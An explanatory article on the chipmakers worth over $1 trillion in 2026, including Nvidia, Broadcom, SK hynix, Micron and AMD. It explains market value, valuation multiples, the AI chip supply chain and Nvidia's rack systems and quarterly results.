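# The trillion-dollar chipmakers of 2026: Nvidia, Broadcom, SK hynix, AMD and their peers

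## Market value and the chips in an AI server

A trillion-dollar chipmaker is a company that designs or manufactures computer chips and whose shares are worth at least $1 trillion in total at the current price. AMD, an American processor company, became the fourth US trillion-dollar chipmaker on 21 September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*. The construction of data centers for artificial intelligence drives these valuations. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a staff memo for members of the US Congress, AI infrastructure accounts for roughly half of the chip industry's revenue and could bring in $500 billion in 2026.

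The chips in an AI server come from a few main suppliers. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI processors and sell them to many customers. Broadcom, also American, helps large technology firms design their own. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures chips that other companies design. SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory chips. Samsung, also South Korean, makes memory chips and manufactures chips for other companies. Intel designs processors and builds them in its own American factories. Its market value had not reached $1 trillion when AMD's did.

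Sales of all AI chips might total $500 billion in 2026, half the market value of a trillion-dollar company. A single company can be worth more than its whole industry sells in a year because market value is the total price of the company's shares, not a measure of annual sales.

### What market value measures

The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines market capitalization, or market value, as the current public price of one share multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. Share price alone is a poor guide to a company's size. In an example from InvestmentNews, a company with 20 million shares at $100 each is worth $2 billion, while one with 10,000 shares at $1,000 each is worth $10 million. The number of shares can also change when a company issues new ones or buys back existing ones. If it splits every share in two, the price of each should halve and the market value should stay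 the same.

The share price is the price of the latest trade, and market value applies it to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold that day. If a company has 10 million shares that last traded at $20, and a buyer then pays $21 for 100 of them, its market value rises by $10 million. Only $2,100 changed hands, and it went to the investor who sold. A company raises money from its shares only when it sells them to investors itself. Shareholders also couldn't turn the full market value into cash, because trying to sell everything at once would push the price down. DFIN (2026), a firm that sells software for financial filings, therefore warns against reading market value as a measure of cash or profitability. At $1 trillion, a 1% move in the share price adds or removes $10 billion, so market values need to be dated.

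Investors compare companies of different sizes using the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share, or equivalently the market value divided by total yearly profit. *Evaluating Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, explains the ratio as what investors pay for a dollar of a company's earnings. At a ratio of 25, they pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit.

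The price-to-earnings ratio depends on which year's profit is used. *What Is the P/E Ratio?*, from the brokerage Charles Schwab, distinguishes the trailing ratio, which uses profit from the past 12 months, from the forward ratio, or forward multiple, which uses the profit analysts expect over the next 12. The forward ratio suits companies that are changing fast, because last year's profit is a poor guide to them, but it depends on forecasts that may turn out wrong. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, notes that some people use the average share price over a year instead of today's, and some use the profit forecast for a later year. Two newspapers can therefore correctly print different multiples for the same company on the same day.

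BDC, Canada's development bank, defines gross margin as the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of producing or selling goods. For a chip designer, those costs include manufacturing and memory, but not the salaries of the engineers who designed the chip, which are subtracted later.

An invented company, Larkfield Chips, shows how the three measures connect. Larkfield has 10 million shares at $20 each, so its market value is $200 million. Analysts expect it to sell $50 million of chips over the next 12 months. Making them will cost $20 million, which leaves $30 million, a gross margin of 60%. Research, sales staff and offices will cost another $20 million, leaving an expected profit of $10 million before tax. Ignoring tax, the market value is 20 times the expected profit, so the forward multiple is 20.

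| What happens to Larkfield | Expected profit | Forward multiple | Market value | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 20 | $200 million | $20 |
| Expected profit doubles | $20 million | 20 | $400 million | $40 |
| Multiple doubles | $10 million | 40 | $400 million | $40 |
| Both double | $20 million | 40 | $800 million | $80 |
| Profit rises by half, multiple halves | $15 million | 10 | $150 million | $15 |

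A shareholder gains the same amount whether the expected profit doubles or the multiple does. In the first case analysts think Larkfield will earn more, while in the second investors are paying more for the same forecast. In the last row, expected profit for the coming year rises but the company's value falls by a quarter, which can happen when investors come to doubt its profits in later years. According to a valuation textbook in the O'Reilly library, multiples generally rise with expected growth and with the share of profit that a company can pay out, and fall with risk.

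The split between profit and multiple is arithmetic, and it can mislead about causes. If Larkfield announces a huge order on Monday, its share price may double at once, while analysts take until Friday to raise their profit forecasts. The multiple rises from 20 to 40 in the meantime. Once the forecasts have doubled too, it returns to 20, and the same rise in value appears to come entirely from profit.

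A modest change in prices can change expected profit a lot. If Larkfield sells the same chips for 20% more, revenue rises to $60 million, the cost of making them stays at $20 million, and profit doubles from $10 million to $20 million. The gross margin rises from 60% to about 67%. A 20% price cut would reduce revenue to $40 million and profit to zero. Companies whose prices rise in shortages and fall in gluts constantly face such swings, especially memory makers.

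### The processors

An AI server is a data center computer built around chips for AI calculations. Its two broad types of chips are logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which hold the data.

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the logic chip found in nearly every computer. It runs programs and can handle almost any kind of task. In an AI server it also coordinates the other chips, a job AMD describes in its annual report for 2025 as orchestrating complex workloads and optimizing memory. AMD and Intel are the best-known designers of CPUs, and Nvidia now designs them too.

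A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the images in video games, which requires calculating the color of millions of dots at once. GPUs turned out to suit AI as well, because training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a chip can split that work among many small calculating units that run at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs contain tens of thousands of these units, according to its *Annual Review* (2026).

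GPUs are programmable, so one design can serve thousands of customers with different models. A custom accelerator is somewhat less flexible. A single customer orders it for its own data centers, so its designers can leave out whatever that customer does not need. The term "AI accelerator" covers both GPUs and custom chips. The best-known custom accelerator is Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit. Google designs it with Broadcom, its long-running partner, while Amazon's own chip unit gets help from smaller firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to *Methodology*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

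Fortune (2025) described the custom chips Broadcom makes for customers such as Google and Meta as cheaper than Nvidia's and better tuned to the buyer's needs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who has a commercial interest in such chips, argues in The National CIO Review's *Broadcom Details AI Backlog Growth and System-Level AI Delivery* that a customer can build into the hardware functions that a general-purpose GPU can perform only in software. But a chip tuned to one kind of calculation may be poorly suited to the next. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote that specialized AI chips see less use than GPUs for this reason, but they relied on a source from January 2021. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) counted Google and Amazon, along with Nvidia and AMD, as the four leading US designers of AI chips.

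### From design to data center

Engineers design an accelerator's circuits with specialized software. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold 85% of the market for this software, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips but leave production to others. The industry calls such companies fabless, because a chip factory is known as a "fab". Nvidia says it works this way partly to avoid many of the costs and risks of owning factories.

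The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon up to 12 inches wide. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines light through a kind of stencil and etches the circuit pattern into the surface. Finishing the chips can take a thousand or more further steps. Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips, or dies. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that it produces fewer than 80 dies for one large Nvidia accelerator, so each flawed die wastes far more of the wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. Samsung also makes wafers for Nvidia.

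Memory comes from different factories. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of computers. It is quick to read and write, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Accelerators process data faster than ordinary DRAM on a circuit board can supply it, so designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which DRAM chips are stacked right beside the accelerator so that data moves between them very fast. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three main suppliers of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and that HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost by the end of 2025.

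Next, a packaging line joins the pieces. Ordinary packaging encloses one chip in a protective case and connects it to a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the accelerator die and the stacks of HBM sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the die and the memory.

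Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before, with the HBM bought earlier still. At 16 weeks, a chip that ships in early December may contain a die made in August. Epoch AI treats these lags as uncertain, and its *FAQ* uses 12 weeks for the logic die. A memory maker can record its sale about two months before the chip designer does. The designer also has to commit early. Nvidia tells its shareholders that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply.

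A shortage of any one part holds up the finished chip. Packaging was the scarce part from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by HBM, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Advanced logic dies were easier to get, because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for the same production lines. Epoch AI found that the four leading designers took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025 but over 90% of its HBM and advanced packaging. Another Epoch AI estimate for packaging is 80–85%, once TSMC had expanded. Suppliers of HBM and advanced packaging could bargain hard during the shortages, but they would have few other customers if AI companies cut their orders.

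System builders mount packaged accelerators on boards with CPUs, ordinary memory and network parts, which carry data between chips and between machines. Nvidia hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. It increasingly sells rack-scale systems, which are whole cabinets that work as one machine. One of its designs connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Broadcom and AMD also sell network parts in competition with Nvidia, so Broadcom can earn money from a data center even if it played no part in making the accelerators. Epoch AI's cost figures cover the accelerator but none of this other equipment.

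The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centers. Some of their purchases go through server makers and distributors, which are among Nvidia's direct customers. Many hyperscalers also rent out their machines, so an AI developer can use thousands of accelerators without owning any. Some also compete with their suppliers, and Nvidia lists the chip teams at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet among its competitors.

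The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the accelerators adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, using huge collections of text, images or other data. Training one model can occupy many thousands of chips. Inference means using the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Each request needs far less computing than training did, but requests keep coming for as long as people use the service, and models that reason at length before answering need much more computing per request. Nvidia told shareholders in 2026 that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload. The company has an interest in that message, because demand for inference continues after a model is finished and grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

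## The chipmakers above $1 trillion in September 2026

On Monday, 21 September 2026, AMD's shares rose about 10% to a record, adding roughly $90 billion to its market value and taking it past $1 trillion for the first time. *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported a share price of $613.31 in morning trading and described AMD as the fourth US chipmaker to top $1 trillion, after Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. *AMD Joins NVIDIA In Elite $1 Trillion Club* (Lilly, 2026) gave the day's high as $616.69 and the closing price as $615.52, so AMD also ended the day above $1 trillion.

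### Why AMD's shares rose

The Reuters story on KSL mentions no new product or contract from AMD that day. Its main explanation comes from Thomas Hayes, chairman of the New York investment firm Great Hill Capital, who said money was "moving back into the AI trade". Hayes argued that investors now saw AI as the only area that could do well if the US Federal Reserve caused an economic slowdown, and that AMD was representative of that area. Ruberry pointed to Meta, a key AMD customer, whose Muse assistant had just topped the free downloads chart in Apple's app store. A popular app could lead Meta to buy more chips for inference, although a download ranking is weak evidence of future orders.

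Other chip shares also rose, but unevenly. The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), a standard measure of US-listed chip shares, gained 2.7%. Broadcom was up only 1.2% in the afternoon, according to TechSpot's *AMD just joined the $1 trillion club, beating Intel to the milestone* (2026), while Intel was up about 12%. AMD and Intel, the two big CPU makers, rose around four times as much as the index. KSL also mentions growing demand for the CPUs that work beside GPUs in inference servers. That fits the pattern better than Meta's app, which has no obvious connection with Intel.

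AMD had come close to $1 trillion once before. Between April and June, the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that holds chip shares, gained 71%, its best quarter ever. *Micron, Intel, and AMD soared last quarter* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that AMD's shares nearly tripled in those three months, adding $615 billion to its value. Those two figures imply that AMD was worth more than $900 billion at the end of June.

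The shares then dipped in July and August. KSL attributes the cooler mood around chipmakers to investors questioning how much the hyperscalers spend on AI, the conflict between the United States and Iran raising oil prices, and markets expecting interest rates to stay high for longer. High rates hurt fast-growing companies in particular, because they reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away. AMD's August forecast for quarterly revenue also disappointed the more hopeful investors, although it was above Wall Street's estimates. The same month, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD expected to double its data center sales in 2027.

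By 21 September AMD's shares had gained 185% since the start of the year, compared with 15.8% for the technology-heavy Nasdaq. AMD's shares were at a record, while the SOX semiconductor index rose that day to its highest level in just over a month but was still below its level earlier in the summer.

### Who was above the mark

Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC and Samsung were also worth more than $1 trillion on 21 September. SK hynix had passed $1 trillion in May, but was probably just below it at the 21 September share price and exchange rate.

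| Company | Country | Main product | First crossing | Approximate value on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | GPUs and rack-scale systems | 30 May 2023 during the day, 13 June 2023 at the close | $5.48 trillion |
| Broadcom | United States | Custom accelerators and network chips | 13 December 2024, also at the close | $1.73 trillion |
| Micron | United States | Memory | 26 May 2026, also at the close | $1.18 trillion |
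| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Memory, phones and other electronics | 6 May 2026 | $1.17 trillion (estimate) |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Chips made to other companies' designs | July 2024 during the day, October 2024 at the close (US-listed shares) | Above $1 trillion |
| AMD | United States | CPUs and GPUs | 21 September 2026, also at the close | Just over $1 trillion |
| SK hynix | South Korea | Memory, especially HBM | 27 May 2026, also at the close | $0.95–0.97 trillion (estimate) |

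The values for Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron come from Lilly. Those for SK hynix and Samsung are estimates based on share prices. Park (2026) reports in *KOSPI regains 7,000 as Samsung Electronics shares surge on record chip exports* that SK hynix closed at 1.87 million won in Seoul and Samsung at 274,000 won, with an exchange rate of 1,381 won to the dollar. Samsung has about 5.9 billion common shares, so they were worth roughly 1,600 trillion won, or $1.17 trillion.

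Newswav's *SK hynix enters the USD 1 trillion market cap club*, which relied on The Korea Herald, put the company's value at about 1,600 trillion won in May, when its share price was 2.279 million won. At the same ratio, a price of 1.87 million won would make SK hynix worth about 1,310 trillion won, or $0.95 trillion. The same calculation from its price and value on 22 June gives $0.97 trillion. Both estimates assume that the number of shares had not changed, and any new shares would raise them. A share price 3–5% higher would have put SK hynix back above $1 trillion.

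### Crossings during the day and at the close

Newspapers usually report that a company has crossed $1 trillion as soon as its share price is high enough, even if the price then falls back. Nvidia first passed $1 trillion during trading on 30 May 2023 but closed below it that day, and first closed above it two weeks later. Reports therefore date its crossing to either May or June 2023.

TSMC has a third possible date for passing $1 trillion, because its shares trade in both Taipei and New York. The New York shares usually cost more than the Taipei shares they represent. TSMC first closed above $1 trillion in October 2024 by the New York price, but not until July 2025 by the Taipei price.

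The three large memory makers all passed $1 trillion in market value within three weeks in May 2026. Samsung was first, on 6 May, according to DPA's *South Korea's SK Hynix worth $1 trillion on soaring AI chip demand* (2026). Micron followed on 26 May, after UBS raised its price target, the share price its analysts expect, from $535 to $1,625. That was the highest target among the 46 brokerages that follow Micron, according to Reuters' *Micron joins $1 trillion club as AI race powers memory chip boom* (2026). Micron's shares were up 18% at $886.60 when Reuters reported the crossing, and they closed up 19%, according to DPA.

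SK hynix passed $1 trillion a day later. Its shares rose as much as 14.9% and closed about 9.3% higher, according to The AI Track's *SK Hynix Hits $1 Trillion Market Cap* (2026). The $1.12 trillion that DPA reported matches that peak. At the close the company was worth closer to $1.07 trillion, so reports from the same day could differ by $50 billion.

SK hynix had been close to $1 trillion for two weeks by then. On 14 May, Reuters reported in *AI boom puts SK Hynix on the cusp $1 trillion market value* (2026) that the company's shares had risen 274% in 2025 and more than 200% in the first months of 2026. Reuters added that if SK hynix passed $1 trillion, South Korea would become the first country outside the United States with more than one trillion-dollar company.

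Investors disagreed about whether such values could last. Semafor reported that some analysts expected a lasting rise in memory-chip shares, which would break with the industry's history of booms and slumps. One fund manager who spoke to CNBC doubted that this pattern would change.

### Why published lists differ

Most American reports on AMD passing $1 trillion counted only the four US companies: Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and AMD. The headline of *AMD beats Intel to the trillion-dollar club as stock price soars* (Roach, 2026), from the technology site Tom's Hardware, instead lists Nvidia, Broadcom and SK hynix as the companies AMD joined.

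Besides Nvidia, Broadcom, SK hynix and AMD, the group included TSMC, Samsung and Micron. One could argue for leaving out TSMC because it is a foundry, and Samsung because it is a conglomerate that also sells phones and televisions. Neither argument applies to Micron, which makes the same kinds of memory as SK hynix and was worth more that day. Roach's headline had room for only a few names and is best read as a set of examples.

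The term "chipmaker" is loosely defined. Google designs the TPU, and its parent, Alphabet, was worth $4.29 trillion on 21 September, according to TechSpot. Lists of chipmakers leave Alphabet out because it earns most of its money from advertising. Intel is a chipmaker by any definition, but it was worth only $643.5 billion.

The Korean companies' value in dollars depends as much on the exchange rate as on the share price. On 22 September, SK hynix's shares fell 1.5% in Seoul, but the won strengthened from 1,381 to 1,358.2 per dollar (Park, 2026, *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market*), so the company's value in dollars rose by about 0.2%. The effect can be much larger over a whole summer. At the late June rate of about 1,540 won per dollar, SK hynix's September share price would have made it worth less than $0.9 trillion.

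Seoul finishes trading seven hours before New York opens, so a list dated 21 September combines Korean prices from before AMD's jump with American prices from after it. Korean chip shares also rose that Monday, but because the SOX had gained 2.78% the previous Friday and South Korea had just reported chip exports of $34.12 billion for the first 20 days of September, more than triple the figure a year earlier. On Tuesday, after Monday's rally in New York, the main Korean share index, the KOSPI, opened 2.2% higher but closed up only 0.15%.

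### SK hynix overtakes Samsung

On 22 June 2026 SK hynix passed Samsung, which had been the most valuable company on the Korean stock exchange since November 2000. By midday SK hynix's common shares were worth about 2,057 trillion won and Samsung's 2,051 trillion, according to Stan (2026), in *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung as Korea’s most valuable company*. SK hynix still led at the close, with a value of 2,080.4 trillion won ($1.35 trillion), less than 1% above Samsung's 2,066.7 trillion, according to Europe Sun's *AI boom lifts SK Hynix above Samsung in market value*.

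SK hynix's shares had risen more than 340% since the start of the year, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea's most valuable company* (2026). Stan attributes the rise to the company's lead in HBM, particularly its position as Nvidia's main supplier.

SK hynix became larger than Samsung by the value of common shares alone, which is the usual comparison in Seoul. Samsung also has preferred shares, which usually pay a slightly higher dividend but carry no vote. They were worth around 180 trillion won, as Stan pointed out, and with them Samsung was still about 8% larger. Someone buying all of Samsung would have to pay for both kinds of share.

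The KOSPI also set a record that day, closing at 9,114.55, according to Jun (2026), in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*. By 21 September it had fallen 23%, to 7,007.72. SK hynix's shares closed at about 2.9 million won on the day it overtook Samsung, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix just surpassed Samsung to become South Korea's most valuable company* (2026), and were 36% lower three months later. The stronger won reduced the loss in dollars to about 28%, which still took the company below $1 trillion. Samsung's shares fell less, and its common shares alone were again worth about a fifth more than SK hynix.

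Micron's value fell over the same months. During trading on 25 June, after a strong forecast, it was worth $1.398 trillion, slightly more than Meta, according to Cleveland Star's *Micron nears Tesla valuation as AI memory demand surges*. By 21 September it had lost about 16%. The fund manager's doubts about memory shares seemed more justified than in May, although Micron was still worth more than on the day it first crossed $1 trillion. AMD, which had been worth less than any of the three memory makers in late June, was now probably worth more than SK hynix.

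## Nvidia and the sale of complete AI systems

GPUs made Nvidia the most valuable chipmaker, but its main product is now a system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack.

### Why GPUs suit neural networks

A neural network, the type of program behind today's AI models, consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into a new list, using a grid of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Every number in the new list is a weighted sum, so the layer multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results:

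output = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3. An output with weights 4 and 1 is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. Another output, with weights 0 and 5, is 0 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 15. Neither sum depends on the other, so two calculating units can work on them at the same time.

A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights and computes 10,000 such sums. Models also process many pieces of text together. With 1,000 pieces, the list of inputs becomes a grid too, and the layer multiplies one grid, or matrix, by another, which takes 10 million independent sums. A CPU has at most a few hundred powerful cores, built to follow long and varied chains of instructions. A GPU can spread the sums over its many small units. Since 2017, Nvidia's data center GPUs have also contained tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step.

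Layers still have to run in order, because each needs the output of the one before. Memory speed is another limit. Fetching a weight from memory takes much longer than multiplying by it, which matters little if the GPU then uses that weight for 1,000 pieces of text. But a model writes its answers one piece at a time. With a single user, the GPU uses each weight only once per fetch, so the speed of the memory determines the speed of the answer. Operators reduce the delay by grouping requests from many users and by buying accelerators with faster memory.

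### From chips to racks

For most of its history Nvidia sold graphics chips and cards that other companies put into their computers. In 2016 it began selling a complete AI server, the DGX-1, which joined eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. In 2020 it bought the network equipment maker Mellanox for about $7 billion, and it later designed its own data center CPU. With those parts it could build a whole rack, and in 2024 it announced the first version with 72 GPUs. The newest version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, began shipping in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

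Selling racks brings in more money per GPU but can lower the gross margin. Suppose a hypothetical chip costs $10 to make and sells for $40, a gross margin of 75%. The seller adds memory, cables and switches that cost $10 and charges $15 for them. The package now costs $20 and sells for $55, so gross profit rises from $30 to $35 while the gross margin falls to about 64%. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points to the same effect in Nvidia's accounts, because the parts of a rack have different cost structures. Nvidia has not published how many racks it shipped or their average price, so outsiders can't calculate the margin on one.

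### Inside the Vera Rubin NVL72

Nvidia published the figures below when it launched the system in January 2026. GB and TB stand for gigabytes and terabytes, and a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| Part | What it does | Published speed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs | Matrix calculations | 50 petaflops each for inference, 35 for training; 288 GB of HBM each, read at up to 22 TB per second |
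| 36 Vera CPUs | Run programs, prepare data and coordinate the GPUs | 88 cores each; up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory each; 1.8 TB per second to the GPUs |
| NVLink 6 switches | Carry data between the GPUs in the rack | 3.6 TB per second for each GPU, counting both directions |
| ConnectX-9 network cards | Connect the rack to other racks | 0.2 TB per second in each direction for each GPU |
| BlueField-4 processors | Handle storage traffic and security | 0.1 TB per second each |

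Together the GPUs can perform up to 3,600 petaflops of inference and hold 20.7 TB of data in HBM. Nvidia measured the petaflops figure with 4-bit numbers, which a chip can process faster than longer, more precise ones. The figure can't be compared directly with the ratings of older chips, which usually refer to 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Large models need many GPUs because they don't fit into one. A model with a trillion four-bit weights takes up 500 GB, while a single Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. Two GPUs could hold the weights, but reading all of them once would take about 11 milliseconds. With 72 GPUs reading at the same time, it takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The system uses the rest of the memory to store data about every conversation in progress.

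GPUs that split a model this way must exchange results in nearly every layer, many thousands of times a second. Within the rack, each GPU can send 1.8 TB per second to the others, about nine times what it can send through the network cards. If the same 72 GPUs sat in nine separate servers, most of their exchanges would go through the slower network cards, and the GPUs would spend more time waiting. The difference is especially large for "mixture of experts" models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialized blocks. The blocks sit on different GPUs, so the text must constantly move between them.

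A small model that fits on one GPU gains much less from this. Buyers of a rack also depend on more parts working together. As Blackwood notes, networking, power, cooling and software increasingly determine how much useful work a large installation does, and an expensive rack that often sits idle is a poor purchase however fast its GPUs are.

Nvidia's latest earnings release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, lists racks already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. According to the release, Nvidia's systems came first in every test of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. Rivals have often entered only some of these tests, so the results don't rank Nvidia against every chip on the market.

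Nvidia also sells parts of the rack separately. OpenAI and Meta are among the companies building systems with its Vera CPUs. Through a program called NVLink Fusion, customers can connect accelerators of their own design to Nvidia's links and switches, so Nvidia can earn something even from a customer that replaces its GPUs. The release describes an expanded partnership with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek on NVLink Fusion. AMD sells a competing rack.

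### CUDA and the cost of leaving

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's GPUs, and it works only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2006, years before neural networks became a large business. It includes a programming language based on C++, tools for finding errors and slow code, and libraries of routines for common tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing data between GPUs.

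Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They work in PyTorch, a free framework in which a single line can describe a whole layer, and PyTorch calls the CUDA routines in the background. It can call AMD's routines instead, so a simple program may run on AMD's GPUs with few changes. But a company that trains or serves large models usually has its own routines, called kernels, tuned by hand for the memory sizes and timing of a particular Nvidia chip. To switch to another chip, it has to rewrite them, make them fast again and check that small differences in rounding don't degrade the model. Its engineers also have to learn new tools and find out why some jobs fail only when thousands of chips run together. The company pays for both systems until this work is finished.

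These costs are mostly fixed. Rewriting a kernel takes about the same effort whether it runs on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. For a university group with 50 GPUs, a 30% saving on hardware would hardly pay for one engineer. A company that spends $10 billion a year on accelerators would save $3 billion, enough to pay thousands of engineers.

The largest customers have therefore made their software run on chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Tools such as Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, let engineers write a kernel once and compile it for chips from different makers, although they often still have to tune it for each chip. AI coding agents should reduce the work further, since an engineer can automatically test a rewritten kernel against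 the original.

But a company that uses several kinds of chip may still buy from Nvidia. Anthropic is expanding its use of Nvidia's systems, according to the release on TechPowerUp. While accelerators are scarce, a company that can use three kinds may buy all three. Having software that runs on all three strengthens its position in price negotiations, which would matter most if supply ever exceeded demand.

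Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that the systems, software and supply chain around Nvidia's chips protect it from competitors. That seems right for the many smaller buyers who need a product that works on arrival, but it is less convincing for the hyperscalers, which can build much of this themselves. Nvidia is also trying to expand in software. It has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and offers free tools that also support competitors' chips.

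### The quarter to October 2026

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier. This was the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ends in late January.

| | Quarter to October 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $96.2 billion | $57.0 billion |
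| Data center revenue | $107.6 billion | $89.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
| – from hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | $48.7 billion | about $35 billion |
| – from other buyers | $47.5 billion | $40.3 billion | about $16 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Net income | $65.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $31.9 billion |

Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net income, the profit left after all costs and taxes, because its research, sales and administration cost only $9.2 billion. Its business outside data centers, including chips for gaming PCs, brought in about $8.2 billion.

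The split of data center revenue comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's SEC filing, and its two figures add up to the total in Nvidia's release. The previous quarter's figures are from S&P Global (2026), and those for October 2025 follow from the growth rates. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of data center revenue. The other buyers include neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, as well as industrial firms and other businesses.

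In August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for about half of the company's data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). The actual share was 45% in that quarter and 44% in the next. Spending by these other customers had nearly tripled within a year, while spending by the hyperscalers had risen by about 70%. In the latest quarter, hyperscaler spending grew faster, rising 23% from the previous quarter compared with 18% for the others.

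A broad customer base would protect Nvidia if one or two hyperscalers cut their budgets. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said in Nvidia's August release that a single AI lab had driven the construction boom a year earlier and that several were now growing at once. But the categories make the customers look more independent of each other than they are. Neoclouds rent much of their capacity to hyperscalers and AI labs, and Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If Microsoft rents fewer GPUs from CoreWeave, Nvidia loses a sale it would have counted under "other buyers".

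### A higher sales forecast and a lower margin

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and a gross margin of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027. Analysts had expected revenue of $125.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Kress also raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

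Part of the increase to $130 billion would come from an extra week, since the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would rise about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growing 20% in the quarter before. Because of the lower margin, gross profit per week would stay near $6.6 billion.

Nvidia's forecasts have tended to be cautious. In August it predicted revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, then beat that by almost $8 billion. If it beat its forecast for the quarter to January by a similar margin, revenue would be nearly $140 billion, and average weekly sales would be about 12% higher than in the previous quarter.

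The expected fall in the margin of about three percentage points would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion in a single quarter. Blackwood lists memory costs and the complexity of rack-scale systems among investors' new questions. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. The margin could recover if customers accept higher prices, but if they resist, the makers of scarce parts such as HBM will keep more of the money that AI companies spend.

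### What $390 billion of supply commitments means

A supply commitment is a promise to buy parts or pay for factory capacity in the future. Nvidia's commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer. The $111 billion increase nearly equals Nvidia's revenue for the quarter.

Chip factories take years to build, and memory makers and packaging companies want some assurance before they expand. Nvidia's early orders give them that assurance and secure parts that its competitors also want. Memory probably makes up much of the total. The figure in the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* would be more than half of all supply commitments in August. The orders also support Nvidia's sales forecast, because more parts allow more sales as long as there is demand. In the August earnings call,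 Kress described the forecast of 70% growth as limited by supply, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

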